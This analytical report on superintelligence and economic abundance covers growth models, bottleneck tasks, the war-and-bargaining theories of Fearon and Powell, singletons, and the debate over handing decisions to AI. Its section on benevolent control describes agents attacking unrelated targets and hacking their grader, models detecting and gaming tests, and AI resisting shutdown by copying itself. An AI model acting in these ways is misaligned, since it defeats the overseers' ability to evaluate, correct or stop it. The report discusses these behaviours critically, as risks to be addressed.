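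Progress grows more slowly than research effort. New ideas get harder to find as a field advances, and researchers working in parallel duplicate some of each other's work. Allowing for both effects, MacAskill and Moorhouse calculate that total research effort would have to grow about 600-fold over a decade to produce a century of progress.

A rough calculation shows why the number is so large. At 4 percent a year, research effort would normally grow about 50-fold over a century. Doing each year's work in a tenth of the time takes at least ten times as many researchers, so effort would have to reach at least 500 times its current level.

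Even the conservative scenario easily exceeds this. It assumes that developers can't make training runs any larger, that AI does not speed up its own improvement, and that other trends slow by about 30 percent. Research effort would still grow fivefold a year, or about ten million-fold in a decade. In the model, that is enough for more than 300 years of progress.

AI researchers expect a slower start. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), the full report of the 2023 survey that Rendall and colleagues cite, the median participant gave a 20 percent chance of explosive technological progress within two years of human-level AI and an 80 percent chance within 30 years. Such a delay would make sense if research and production require more than thinking.

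### How bottleneck tasks limit output

Most products need many kinds of work. Even if AI reads every scan and writes every medical record for free, a hospital still needs nurses to turn patients and surgeons to operate. Economists call such tasks complements, because having more of one does not make up for a lack of another. They measure this with the elasticity of substitution. An elasticity of 0.5 means that if one task becomes 10 percent cheaper relative to another, people use only about 5 percent more of it relative to the other.

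Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, use this value for the whole economy. Suppose that tasks fall into two halves that cost the same today. AI can do the first half, such as writing and analysis, and only people can do the second, such as nursing and construction. Let *a* be the amount of work done in the first half and *b* the amount in the second, each compared with today. At an elasticity of 0.5, their equation for total output reduces to

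output = 1 / (0.5/*a* + 0.5/*b*).

Today *a* and *b* both equal 1, and so does output. If AI makes the first half a hundred times as plentiful while workers in the second half carry on as before, output is 1 / (0.005 + 0.5), or 1.98. Even if AI makes the first half a million times as plentiful, output stays just under 2, because the second half of the cost of production remains.

Output rises further if workers change jobs. If everyone who used to write and analyse moves to nursing and construction, and does that work equally well, *b* doubles to 2. Output then approaches a ceiling of 1 / (0.5/2), or 4. A fourfold increase would be extraordinary by historical standards, but it would take years because workers would have to retrain, as an accountant would to become a surgeon.

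The ceiling rises steeply as AI takes over more tasks:

| Share of tasks that AI makes almost free | Output if workers stay in their jobs | Output if all workers move to the remaining tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 times today's | 4 times |
| 90% | 10 times | 100 times |
| 99% | 100 times | 10,000 times |

Automating the last few tasks therefore raises the ceiling far more than automating the first half. An economy in which AI does 90 percent of tasks has a ceiling 100 times lower than one in which it does 99 percent. This helps explain why optimists and sceptics reach such different conclusions about the same AI systems. With superintelligence, an economy might reach the top row very quickly and then stay there until someone builds good robots.

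These figures also depend on the elasticity, whose value economists have not settled. Korinek and colleagues take theirs from an estimate for three broad groups of occupations and note that other estimates range from below 1 to above 1. At 0.25, the two results for the first row would be only 1.3 and 2.5. At 1 or above, there would be no ceiling, because people could keep substituting cheap tasks for expensive ones.

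### When robots do the remaining tasks

If robots can do nursing and construction as well as people can, *b* no longer depends on the number of workers. Multiplying both kinds of work by ten, or by a thousand, multiplies output by the same amount. The number of machines then limits output, but that number can grow because machines can build more machines.

Altman imagines people building the first million humanoid robots in the ordinary way. These robots would then dig up minerals, drive trucks and run factories to produce more robots, chip factories and data centres. MacAskill and Moorhouse call this an industrial explosion. They expect it to start gradually because people would have to help build the first capable robots, although AI could design the machines and direct the workers.

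How fast such an economy grows depends on how much its machines produce and how much of that goes into new machines. Suppose that machines worth $100 make goods worth $30 a year. Their owners invest half of this, $15, in new machines, while $5 worth of old ones wear out. The stock of machines then grows by $10, or 10 percent a year, and doubles in about seven years. Several East Asian economies grew about this fast in the late twentieth century.

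Better ideas would speed this up. If new designs let the same machines produce $120 worth of goods, the stock would grow 55 percent a year and double every 19 months. Automated production would also pay for more automated research, which would improve the designs again. Economists call growth explosive when its rate keeps rising like this.

Robots could also become much cheaper. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare them with solar panels, whose price per watt has fallen more than 200-fold since 1976 while total installed capacity has grown more than 100,000-fold. The price fell about 27 percent with each doubling of capacity. If robots followed the same path, going from one million to one billion of them would cut the price by about 96 percent, for example from $50,000 to about $2,100. They may not follow it, because a robot has many more moving parts than a solar panel and needs motors, metals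 and batteries that may not become cheaper at the same rate.

### The assumption that divides growth models

Bottleneck tasks can also hold back the production of ideas. Suppose that half of research spending goes to thinking and half to experiments, and that AI increases the amount of thinking ten million-fold while the number of experiments stays the same. A century of progress in a decade requires a 600-fold increase in total research. If the elasticity of substitution between thinking and experiments is 0.5, total research only doubles, but if it is 1, total research grows more than 3,000-fold.

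Because experiments could slow research down, MacAskill and Moorhouse raise the required increase in thinking from about 1,000-fold to 10,000-fold. This is reasonable if extra thinking can make up for missing experiments. If it cannot, scientists have to run more experiments, however much thinking is available.

They give several reasons to expect thinking to achieve a lot. AI could reanalyse old data, replace some experiments with simulations, and spend the equivalent of millions of years of human work planning the most informative experiments. The prospect of large returns would attract money for new laboratories, which robots could eventually run. They also argue that progress is an average over all fields, so mathematics and computer science could make up for slow progress elsewhere. This last argument is weak support for the abundance scenario, because even a century of progress in mathematics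 would not cure a patient or build a house.

Improving AI software may be an exception, because developers run most of their experiments on computers. Even so, progress may not accelerate, because each improvement may be harder to find than the last. Rapid progress will last only if each doubling of research effort at least doubles the software's performance. MacAskill and Moorhouse think progress is about as likely to accelerate as not. Medicine and engineering would still require experiments, even with better software.

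Models that produce explosive growth generally assume that machines can eventually do every essential task, including physical ones, or that something else can replace the tasks they can't do. If people must still do even one essential task that has no good substitute, output cannot grow much faster than people get better at that task. Korinek and colleagues treat physical research tasks as a bottleneck, so they find only a small boost from AI-driven innovation by 2030. They say this is probably a lower bound because their model omits some of the feedback between research and automation. The model also omits rapid advances in robotics, which is largely why it stops at 2030.

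They also name two papers whose models do allow explosive growth, by Aghion, Jones and Jones (2019) and by Davidson, Halperin, Houlden and Korinek (2026). Korinek also worked on the cautious model. Which result an economist reaches depends on what he assumes machines will be able to do and over how many years.

### What 2026 has shown so far

Altman's prediction for 2026 came true. In October, OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus, as the company reported in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (2026). *The Mathocalypse* (2026), by the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, describes the models' proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns the limits of approximate solutions to hard computing problems. Mathematics has almost none of the bottlenecks that Amodei lists, since a proof needs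 no cells, patients or permits, and a computer can check it. These results are strong evidence that AI can produce important new ideas, but weaker evidence of how quickly it can advance medicine.

AFP's *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots* (2026) reports that Google DeepMind's model makes three-day hurricane forecasts that are on average as good as the two-day forecasts of earlier models, which gives people more time to leave. Researchers already had decades of weather records to train on, and they can check the forecasts against each new storm within days.

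Medicine has moved more slowly, because doctors still have to give patients the drugs that AI helps find and wait for the results. On 9 September, Insilico Medicine gave the first patient in a late-stage trial a dose of rentosertib, a drug for lung scarring that AI helped find. The company calls it the first late-stage trial of a drug from generative AI (*Insilico Medicine Doses First Patient in GENESIS-IPF-3...*, 2026). The trial's lead investigator expects approval to take three to four years if it goes well.

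According to Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* (2026), a drug candidate typically takes seven to eight years to get through the American or European approval process. At that pace, a cure would have to enter the process by about 2028 to reach patients by 2036, the end of the period in which he thinks AI could cure most major diseases. He warns that a surge of new candidates would overload regulators. He wants them to decide now what evidence they would need before accepting AI simulations in place of some animal tests, and computer-generated comparison groups in place of some patients.

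Better drugs would shorten the wait even without reform. The number of patients a trial needs falls roughly with the square of the drug's effect, so a drug that works three times as well needs about a ninth as many patients. Regulators also move faster when the benefit is obvious, as when they approved the first mRNA vaccines against COVID-19 in nine months. But a small trial may miss a rare side effect, and a disease that develops over ten years still takes years to study.

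Arena Magazine's *Life, Liberty, and Superintelligence* (2025) raises the harder problem of how to test drugs if AI designs a different one for each patient, since no large group of people would take the same drug. It accepts that AI could suggest better rules, but notes that people have suggested reforms for decades and that politicians decide whether to adopt them.

AI also needs chips and electricity. The International Energy Agency expects data centres to double their electricity use to 1,000 terawatt-hours by 2030, according to Asianet Newsable's *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030* (2026). Slow grid connections and shortages of memory, chip packaging and power equipment are slowing growth. In Conversations with Tyler's *Sam Altman on Trust, Persuasion, and the Future of Intelligence*, Altman says energy is the main constraint on building more chips.

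So far, these shortages have not stopped the growth the optimists count on. Epoch AI estimates in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (2026) that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter is growing 2.5-fold a year. This is slower than the roughly sixfold growth of 2023, but it matches the rate MacAskill and Moorhouse assumed. For now, power and chips are less of an obstacle to their forecast than laboratories and clinical trials.

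### Abundant knowledge and abundant goods

Superintelligence could make knowledge abundant long before it made goods abundant, because knowledge costs almost nothing to copy. Once one person has a proof, a forecast or the formula for a drug, everyone can use it without leaving anyone with less, whereas each house or dose of vaccine has to be made separately. For example, a better hurricane forecast can reach a whole coast in seconds, but families still need a car and somewhere to go in order to evacuate.

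Knowledge can reduce the need for goods and labour. Amodei gives the example of malaria, which is hard to eradicate partly because people need treatment each time they catch it. A vaccine that worked after a single dose would require far fewer visits from health workers. Releasing mosquitoes that cannot carry the disease might take even less labour, because they would spread by themselves.

Even so, Amodei expects only about half of the health benefits to reach the poorest countries within 5 to 10 years, and calls for a large effort to achieve that. The gap will probably be wider for housing, transport and energy, which need far more material and construction per person than a vaccine. Early abundance might be uneven, with excellent medical and legal advice on every phone while rents and electricity prices stay high.

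### Whether AI can end scarcity

Robots might eventually close much of that gap, but some things would stay scarce. University of Bergen philosopher Jens Jørund Tyssedal argues in his forthcoming article *The Mirage of Abundance* that AI cannot end scarcity, and so cannot bring social harmony that way. He builds on the economist Fred Hirsch's work on different kinds of limits to growth, and focuses on goods whose supply is hard or impossible to increase, such as unspoilt nature, homes in cities, attractive jobs and high status.

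Suppose a lake has room for 100 houses and 1,000 families want one. If robots make every family ten times richer, they can all bid ten times as much. The price then rises tenfold, the same 100 families get the houses, and the other 900 still can't afford one.

Some goods confer status, such as a place at the most exclusive school or the top job in a company, and people value them partly because others don't have them. Hirsch called these positional goods. Even a superintelligent machine could not supply them to everyone, because they would lose that part of their value if everyone had them.

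Superintelligence itself might be scarce, since Zuckerberg expects that computing power will always be finite. Meta plans to auction it among customers who pay for more than the free version, which may be a sensible way to share a limited supply.

The best reply is that ending scarcity and ending deprivation are different goals. Children's deaths from malaria, for example, are not the result of competition for status. MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine enough material wealth to give everyone a way of life that today's billionaires would envy. That would be an enormous gain even if people still competed for scarce goods such as lakeside houses. In a discussion of the online post *post scarcity is bullshit*, one commenter adds that health, long life and security could all be abundant, unless the population grows so much that space and energy run short.

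The supply of some of Tyssedal's examples is also less fixed than it seems. Fast, cheap transport would bring more homes within reach of a city centre, and better farming could return land to nature. People can also gain status in many separate groups, so somebody unknown at work may be the best player in a chess club. But new goods can also give people new things to compete over. *A conversation I’ve heard never*, another online essay, predicts that the "rat race" will continue despite material plenty unless people change how they organise society.

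Tyssedal is right that AI cannot give everyone everything they want, so abundance would not remove all conflicts of interest. This doesn't rule out the more modest claim that abundance could end hunger, most disease and the worst poverty. Tyssedal also concludes that as long as people's interests conflict, some people will have a reason to misuse powerful AI. The strength of that reason depends on how much people would still care about rank, land and influence once their other needs were met.

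## Whether abundance would bring peace, and who would be in control

Rich countries can still have conflicting interests, so abundance alone would not guarantee peace. Advocates of the peaceful scenario expect superintelligence to help by giving states less to fight over, making leaders less likely to misjudge each other, making treaties easier to verify and enforce, or making a single authority strong enough to prevent war.

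### Less to fight over

In a 2018 talk, *Paretotopian Goal Alignment*, the engineer Eric Drexler asked what would change if humanity suddenly had a thousand times as many resources. In a more detailed 2024 essay of the same title, he argues that when two countries divide a fixed total, one can gain only what the other loses, but if the total is about to grow a thousandfold, getting a fair share matters far more than getting the largest share.

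Drexler measures the value of wealth on a logarithmic scale, on which each doubling is worth the same. Suppose two countries each start with half the total wealth. If the total grows a thousandfold and they split it evenly, each gains ln 1,000, or 6.9. A country that took 90 percent would have 1,800 times its original wealth, a gain of ln 1,800, or 7.5. If a failed attempt to take that share would leave the country no richer than before, the attempt is worth making only if the chance of failure is below 8 percent. If the total grew by only half, the attempt would be worth making at any chance of failure below 59 percent. A failed attempt could also start a war, which makes trying even less attractive.

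Drexler notes that this works only if governments see the whole expansion as one decision. A thousandfold expansion is about ten doublings, and few governments plan that far ahead. For a government that looks only one doubling ahead, an even split is worth 0.69 and a 90 percent share is worth 1.28, so it would accept a 46 percent chance of failure to try for the larger share.

The argument is weakest on security. It treats wealth as something to enjoy, but a country can also spend it on weapons, and then its neighbours care how much it has. Drexler concedes that the desire for power over others "remains problematic". He believes good defences could keep a poorer country safe from a richer one, but he doesn't argue for this in the essay.

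### Fewer misjudgements

War destroys things that both sides want, so they would do better to agree in advance on roughly the division that a war would produce. One reason they sometimes fail to, according to Fearon (1995) in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, is that each government knows more than the other about its own strength and resolve, and has reason to exaggerate both. An online essay, *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?*, gives the example of Soviet military parades, where the same planes reportedly circled back over the horizon to make the air force look larger.

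Rendall and colleagues cite several scholars, including Sarah Kreps, who think AI could reduce such errors. It could supply better information and might be less prone to the emotions and mental shortcuts that distort human decisions. Two governments with good AI advisers would then make similar estimates of who would win a war, and could settle without fighting.

But each government could also use AI to deceive the other. Rendall and colleagues expect AGI to enable large-scale deception and propaganda, including by third parties who want a war. They also quote the security scholar James Johnson, who warns that AI trained partly on human data will absorb the biases of states and designers.

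Accurate information can also give a government a reason to fight. *War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell, 2006) uses the example of Britain in the 1930s. British leaders did not know how much Hitler wanted, so they made concessions they hoped would satisfy him. They went to war once they were more certain of his aims, because they then believed that no concession they could accept would be enough. Civil wars can also continue when both sides are well informed. Of the 123 that began between 1945 and 1999, 70 lasted at least five years, although the two sides usually know each other's strength well after a few years. Better information would prevent some wars, but only those that begin with a mistake.

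### Treaties that states can verify and enforce

Agreements take people a lot of time to negotiate, monitor and enforce. *Positive visions for AI*, another online essay, predicts that AI will reduce the time all of this takes. For example, an inspection agency could use AI to check every satellite image and shipping record for signs of a hidden data centre. Rendall and colleagues also cite Nick Bostrom and others for the idea that AI might let states make binding commitments.

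*Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?* suggests that better lie detectors could show whether leaders mean to keep the treaties they sign. It also suggests that developers could train a superintelligent system to refuse to help its own government dominate other countries.

A lie detector can show what a leader intends today, but not what that leader or a successor will want in ten years. An AI system that refuses improper orders would reassure other countries only if they could inspect its training and be sure that nobody would retrain it. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic over military uses of Claude suggests that governments may not want such a system. Rendall and colleagues expect the same technology to help with coercion, because a state that could bind itself to a treaty could also bind itself to carry out a threat.

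Enforcement is even harder. States keep treaties partly because they would lose trade and allies by breaking them, but a state with a decisive strategic advantage could ignore these losses. Enforcement would have to be working before any state gained that advantage.

### A single authority

The most radical proposal is to end the rivalry between states. *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) defines a singleton as a world order with one decision-making agency at the top. That agency can prevent any threat to its supremacy and control the main features of its territory, such as taxes and borders. A democratic world republic, a world dictatorship or a superintelligent machine could each be a singleton. A singleton need not run everything; a machine might only enforce a few rules, such as a ban on war, and otherwise leave countries to govern themselves.

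A singleton would end arms races because it would have no rivals. It could also stop anyone from building a cheap weapon capable of destroying humanity. Bostrom and colleagues consider such a weapon a serious possibility, and say it might justify a path of development that gives somebody a decisive strategic advantage, which they could use to stabilise the world if necessary. In 2005 Bostrom thought it more likely than not that a singleton would eventually form, pointing to the long trend from bands of hunter-gatherers to nation states and international organisations.

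Bostrom acknowledges that the main danger is that a bad singleton would ruin a whole civilisation. When one country among many adopts a disastrous economic system, its people can leave, its rivals can overtake it, and its reformers can point to neighbours who live better. A world under one authority would lose these protections unless the authority deliberately kept a variety of societies within it. With good enough surveillance, such an authority might last forever.

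Creating a singleton could be just as dangerous, because powerful states would probably resist anyone who tried to impose one by force. Countries might instead agree to create one after a catastrophe. The League of Nations and the United Nations both followed world wars, but neither came close to being a singleton.

### A coalition of democracies

In *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei proposed something between a world of rivals and a singleton. A coalition of democracies would secure its supply of chips, develop AI quickly and keep the best chips from its adversaries. It would use its lead to gain military superiority, and would share the benefits of AI with more and more countries in return for their support. Eventually even its worst adversaries would be isolated, and would be better off accepting the same offer than continuing to compete. Amodei compared this to Atoms for Peace, the 1950s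 American programme that offered other countries civilian nuclear technology.

The plan combines several of the arguments for peace. The shared benefits give other countries less reason to fight, and the coalition's strength lets it enforce the rules. A coalition would also be harder for one leader to abuse than a single state, because its members could object or leave, at least while each had some power of its own.

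The coalition plan is weakest in the period before the coalition has won. Rendall and colleagues observe that Leopold Aschenbrenner's similar plan seems to assume that China would not start a preventive war while the United States built superintelligence. They doubt that the United States could then intimidate or disarm China without unacceptable losses. A coalition would face the same difficulty, and a promise to share the benefits later might not solve it.

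### Why a country might fight before it falls behind

Fearon's other main explanation for war is the commitment problem. Even if two states understand each other perfectly and both prefer a peaceful bargain to war, they may fail to reach one because one of them will have a reason to break it later. A state that expects to be overtaken may fight because it fears the peace it would have to accept once its rival is stronger, even if it does not fear an attack.

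Fearon illustrates this with Germany in 1914. Its leaders feared that Russia's growing power would let it push harder in the Balkans and endanger Germany's ally, Austria-Hungary. Russia might have avoided a war by promising restraint, but nobody could have held it to that promise once it was stronger.

A larger total does not remove this motive, as a simple example shows. Countries A and B now produce 50 units each, and A will soon have superintelligence. If B attacks now, it has an even chance of winning control of everything, but the war destroys 20 percent of future output. Attacking is therefore worth 0.5 × 0.8, or 40 percent, of the future total to B. If B waits, its chance of winning a later war falls to 5 percent. Threatening that war could then force A to leave B only 0.05 × 0.8, or 4 percent, of the total. Even if A promises B half, B could not enforce the promise, so it still has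 a motive to attack now.

| Future total | What A promises B | What B can be sure of | What B expects from fighting now |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 50 | 4 | 40 |
| 1,000 | 500 | 40 | 400 |
| 100,000 | 50,000 | 4,000 | 40,000 |

In every row, B would rather have the promised half than fight, but would rather fight than accept only the amount it can be sure of getting. Growth also removes one way to avoid the fight. If the total stayed at 100, A could give B its own 50 units today, which would more than make up for the 36 that B loses by waiting. With a future total of 1,000, B loses 360 by waiting, and A still has only 50 units to give today.

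Fearon's general condition gives the same result. B attacks if

δ*p*<sub>2</sub> − *p*<sub>1</sub> > *c*(1 − δ)².

Here *p*<sub>1</sub> and *p*<sub>2</sub> are A's chances of winning a war now and later, *c* is B's loss from fighting the war, and δ, between 0 and 1, is how much a state values next year's share compared with this year's. Fearon measures *c* relative to the value of what the states are dividing. If that value rises a thousandfold and the damage from war rises with it, *c* stays the same. If the damage stays the same, *c* shrinks and war becomes more tempting.

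Drexler could answer that B should be content with the last row, because even 4,000 units is 80 times what it has now, and few governments would risk that for an even chance of ruin. This is a good answer as long as B can be sure of some share. But if A gains a decisive strategic advantage, B's chance of winning a later war falls from 5 percent to zero. B can then be sure of no share, however large the total, and depends entirely on A's goodwill.

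A war with nuclear weapons could destroy far more than 20 percent of B's future, so sabotage would look better to B than an attack. If Fearon is right that even superintelligence probably could not disarm a nuclear power, B would also keep enough bargaining power to secure a decent share. The case for a peaceful transition therefore depends more on whether nuclear deterrents survive than on how rich everyone becomes.

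Powell finds that large, rapid shifts in power underlie several kinds of commitment problem. If power shifts slowly, the declining side loses little in any one year, and the rising side can compensate it as the shift happens. An intelligence explosion would be the worst case because it could shift power so far and so fast. Slowing AI progress could therefore make war less likely, as well as giving developers more time for safety work.

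Fearon also points out that a rising state can give away some of its new strength to avoid being attacked. In older European diplomacy, states that gained territory sometimes let their rivals gain some too. With AI, the rising state could share chips, models or control of a joint project, so that the other side could protect its own share. Amodei's coalition would share the products of AI, such as medicines and economic growth, while denying its adversaries the best chips. Sharing the chips would make the coalition's promise more credible, but would give autocracies the power that Amodei wants to keep from them.

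These models do not explain every war. *An Economic Theory of War* (Monteiro and Debs, 2018) points out that the models predict rising states will stay peaceful, because they gain by waiting. Yet Germany and Japan were relatively weak and rising when they entered the Second World War. The country that is ahead in AI could also start a war, especially if it expects its lead to be short.

### What benevolent control would require

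Even if the transition happened without a war, superintelligence would be benevolent only if the systems were aligned, the people controlling them were legitimate and restrained, and society had a way to correct mistakes.

Alignment is not yet reliable. Developers train AI systems by rewarding good behaviour, but Rendall and colleagues explain that developers can infer little about a system's goals from its behaviour. Many different goals can produce the same behaviour in training but different behaviour in the real world. Capable systems also find unintended ways to earn rewards, and some knowingly break rules to do so.

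The clearest example is the Hugging Face incident of July 2026, when OpenAI's agents attacked targets unrelated to their task. According to Amodei, they also sacrificed themselves for the success of the group and tried to hack the system that graded them. Amodei runs Anthropic, a competitor of OpenAI, but he says similar, less severe incidents have happened across the industry, including at his own company. The incident shows that agents working together can do serious things nobody asked for while trying to get a good score, though the damage was small and none of this behaviour implies a wish to rule over people.

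Testing might catch such behaviour before release, but Rendall and colleagues report that leading models can often tell when they are being tested and sometimes adapt. Suppose a model breaks the rules in 5 percent of real tasks, but recognises nine out of ten tests and follows the rules in those. Testers will see it break the rules in only 0.5 percent of tests. A good result is therefore weaker evidence of good behaviour than it appears, and a more capable model may be better at recognising tests.

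In the 2023 survey of AI researchers, 40 percent saw at least an even chance that power-seeking AI would emerge by 2043. Some writers hope that a superintelligent system would work out the right values for itself. Rendall and colleagues reply that philosophers dispute whether all intelligent beings would reach the same moral conclusions, and that a system could understand morality without caring about it.

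An aligned system could still do great harm, because it would serve whoever controlled it. Rendall and colleagues expect states to demand AI that serves their own interests rather than humanity's. Restraint would have to come from institutions such as courts, elections and independent inspectors, which would need enough power to overrule the people giving orders. Amodei's coalition would begin with countries that have such institutions, but it would give their leaders more power than these institutions have ever had to check.

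To correct a system's mistakes, people must be able to switch it off or change it. A superintelligent system with almost any goal would have reason to prevent this, because it could not achieve the goal once it was off. Rendall and colleagues think it could spread copies of itself over the internet or persuade people to leave it running. People must also be able to notice that something is wrong. Castro (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* that the historian Yuval Noah Harari fears nobody will understand finance, politics or science any more within 5 to 20 years. Elections would then still take place, but voters could not tell whether the systems were serving them well.

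### The dispute over handing decisions to AI

Some people in the industry think humans should give up part of this control on purpose. In *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* (Axios, 25 November), Mills (2026) reported a consensus among some Anthropic employees that humanity would, and in many cases should, hand over authority to superintelligent systems if it could do so safely. Supporters argue that people should drive much less once statistics show that self-driving cars are safer than human drivers. By the same reasoning, they say, keeping control of decisions that AI makes better would be irrational or even unethical.

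Mills linked the view to Amodei's earlier remarks. In a February interview, Amodei had said of life-and-death decisions that "we really want to turn it over" to AI. *Machines of Loving Grace* suggested a possible economy in which AI systems distribute resources based on what the systems think makes sense to reward in people, perhaps drawing on human values. But Amodei had also said that in many cases people should stay in charge even if they made worse decisions than AI would.

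Rival executives objected. Alexandr Wang, who leads Meta's AI work, wrote, "We should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI." Sam Altman said, "I want people to have the agency over the future," and, according to Castro, called a gradual handover a "terrible idea".

Amodei replied the same day that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted to "surrender human free will". He wrote that neither efficiency nor security could justify giving up "legitimacy or self-determination". *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he too called handing governance to AI "a terrible idea". He distinguished this from letting AI complete tasks such as driving a car, designing a cancer drug or writing software, and has mixed views about AI doing such tasks. He also said it might be necessary to limit how independently AI builds its successors, and to slow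 some uses of AI so that people can adapt to job losses.

He then accused other chief executives of "vibes-based commercial and political positioning". He said they repeated slogans about human control "without actually doing anything different in their products", as Mills (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will*. That criticism seems partly fair, since all these companies sell systems that do more and more work without supervision. But The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026) noted that Amodei's post did not address his earlier remarks. Axios stood by its report.

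The executives' public positions are therefore close, and the belief that Mills described extends beyond Anthropic. In *The Silent Consensus* (Ball, 2026), a lecture published a week before the dispute, Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, urged his audience at Harvard to reject the idea that machines will inevitably replace people as the driving force of society. "It is consensus because people share the intuition that it is inevitable," he said, according to The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026). In *Handing over humanity*, Teslo (2026) quotes an employee of a large AI company who expects a benevolent AI to rule everyone. He told her that he did not prefer this outcome but could see no other option once superintelligence existed. These are anecdotes, and nobody has published a survey showing how many AI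 researchers agree.

Amodei's distinction between governing and completing tasks is clear for developing a cancer drug but not for much of what governments do. Officials decide who receives a disability pension, which companies to inspect and which prisoners to release. Each of these decisions is a task that an AI system might do more accurately than the official. A government that delegated all of them would hand over much of its work without ever voting to do so.

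It may be more useful to ask whether people could reverse a decision to rely on AI. A city that allows self-driving cars can ban them after a bad year, because it still has roads, licences and people who can drive. A state that lets AI run its army, its courts and the training of the next AI systems might have nobody left in government who knows how to do that work or has the power to stop the AI.

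## How companies could displace workers

A company can decide whether to give a task to AI mostly by comparing the cost of AI with the cost of an employee, while governments may argue for years over which decisions to hand over. The displacement scenario results from companies making this choice millions of times. The effect on workers depends on how many tasks AI takes over, what other work is available, and how quickly people can move to it.

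### One company's decision

Suppose an insurance company spends $40 an hour on a claims handler, including taxes and office costs. The handler settles four claims an hour, so each claim costs $10. An AI system could settle a claim with $3 worth of computing, but an employee would have to spend six minutes checking the result, which would cost another $4. The total would be $7, so the company would save $3 on every claim it gave to AI.

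More generally, let *w* be the hourly wage and *r* the hourly cost of running the machine, including supervision. If a worker completes *p*<sub>L</sub> units of a task in an hour and the machine completes *p*<sub>K</sub>, the company uses the machine when

*r* / *p*<sub>K</sub> < *w* / *p*<sub>L</sub>.

An AI system that is no better than a worker can still be cheaper, even after the company has paid someone to correct its mistakes. Whether it is cheaper also depends on local wages. In a country where a claims handler costs $8 an hour, the handler costs $2 per claim, while the same AI system with a local checker costs $3.80, so the handler keeps the job.

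Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* reports that the cost of a given level of AI performance has fallen about 13-fold a year since 2023 on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill. If office work followed the same trend, AI that now costs a hundred times as much as a worker for the same task would match the worker's cost in less than two years. For the insurer, a 13-fold drop would cut the computing cost from $3 to 23 cents, but the total only from $7 to $4.23, because somebody still checks each claim. The company would save more from a system reliable enough to need no checking.

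### Automation, augmentation and new tasks

Most jobs contain many tasks, and AI doesn't affect every task in the same way. Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?*, a web page explaining the company's economic model, gives the example of a nurse. AI might record patients' vital signs and order supplies without her, which is automation. It might help her draft discharge instructions, which is augmentation, because she still does the task, only faster. It can't bathe a patient, but it could create new tasks, such as reviewing a care plan that AI has proposed.

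Automation and augmentation can reduce the cost of a task by the same amount but differ in who gets paid for it. Suppose a contract review takes $100 worth of a lawyer's time and AI brings the cost down to $90. Most of the $90 is still wages if AI augments the lawyer, but it goes to the owners of the software and computers if AI automates the review. The client saves $10 in both cases, but under automation lawyers lose $100 in wages. Economists call automation "so-so" when the saving is small compared with the wages workers lose.

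Augmentation can also eliminate jobs if demand for the work doesn't grow enough to offset the time saved. If AI lets lawyers review contracts in a third less time, reviews become cheaper and clients order more of them. At an elasticity of substitution of 0.5, the value in the earlier bottleneck example, the number of reviews rises by about 22 percent and lawyers' total hours fall by 18 percent. At an elasticity of 1.5, the number of reviews rises by 84 percent and total hours rise by 22 percent.

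### How the effects spread

Lawyers who lose their jobs look for new ones, and the extra competition holds down the pay of lawyers who are still employed. But cheaper legal work leaves clients with money to spend on other things. Anthropic's web page gives construction as an example. If AI speeds up designs and permits, developers can start more projects and need more builders, whose wages rise.

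Automation also increases the demand for capital such as data centres, chips and other equipment. While these are scarce, their owners can charge more for them. As companies build more, competition brings the return on capital back towards normal, and in standard economic models all the lasting gain then goes to wages. Workers on average can therefore gain from automation if the economy can add machines quickly enough and some tasks are still left to people.

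Korinek and colleagues derive an approximate rule for how workers and owners divide the gain. If workers start with 60 percent of income and owners of capital with 40 percent, then

rise in average wage ≈ cost saving on workers' tasks − ⅔ × rise in the price of capital.

Suppose AI cuts the average cost of the tasks that workers used to do by 6 percent. If the price of renting capital stays the same, wages rise by 6 percent. If that price rises by 3 percent, wages rise by 4 percent, and if it rises by 9 percent, wages don't rise at all.

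### A model of the American economy in 2030

Korinek and colleagues combine these effects in a model of the US economy up to 2030. Anthropic's research institute published their paper, *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, in September 2026. Anthropic has an interest in how the public sees AI's effects, but the paper gives all its equations, and anyone can change the model's main inputs in an online version.

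The model divides workers between cognitive occupations, which cover management, professional, sales and office work and employ 62 percent of workers, and all other occupations, such as construction, cleaning and driving. AI directly affects only the cognitive group. Within that group, companies follow the same rule as the insurer and assign each performance of a task to labour or capital, whichever costs less. A company may therefore use AI for some contract reviews and people for others.

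The scenarios differ in how capable and widespread AI becomes and in how much it disrupts work:

| Input for 2030 | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of workers' tasks that AI can affect | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| How often companies use AI for those tasks | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Productivity gain where they use it | 35% | 57% | 123% |
| Share of AI use that is automation | 50% | 75% | 90% |
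| New tasks for people per 100 automated | 50 | 25 | 0 |

Multiplying the first two rows gives the share of today's work that AI does, which is 4, 12 or 30 percent depending on the scenario. The model's starting point for mid-2026 is 14 percent times 10 percent, or 1.4 percent, so the extreme scenario requires AI's share to grow about 21-fold in three and a half years.

By one estimate that Korinek and colleagues cite, new tasks roughly kept pace with automated ones in the United States from 1947 to 1987, but made up for only about half of them from 1987 to 2017. The modest scenario continues the later pattern. The extreme scenario assumes that AI also does any new cognitive work. Nobody has observed this with an earlier technology, but it would follow if AI could learn new tasks as easily as people do.

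### Why displaced workers would not find jobs at once

If wages were perfectly flexible and workers could easily switch jobs, automation would change what people do and earn but leave few of them unemployed. The model includes three obstacles to these adjustments.

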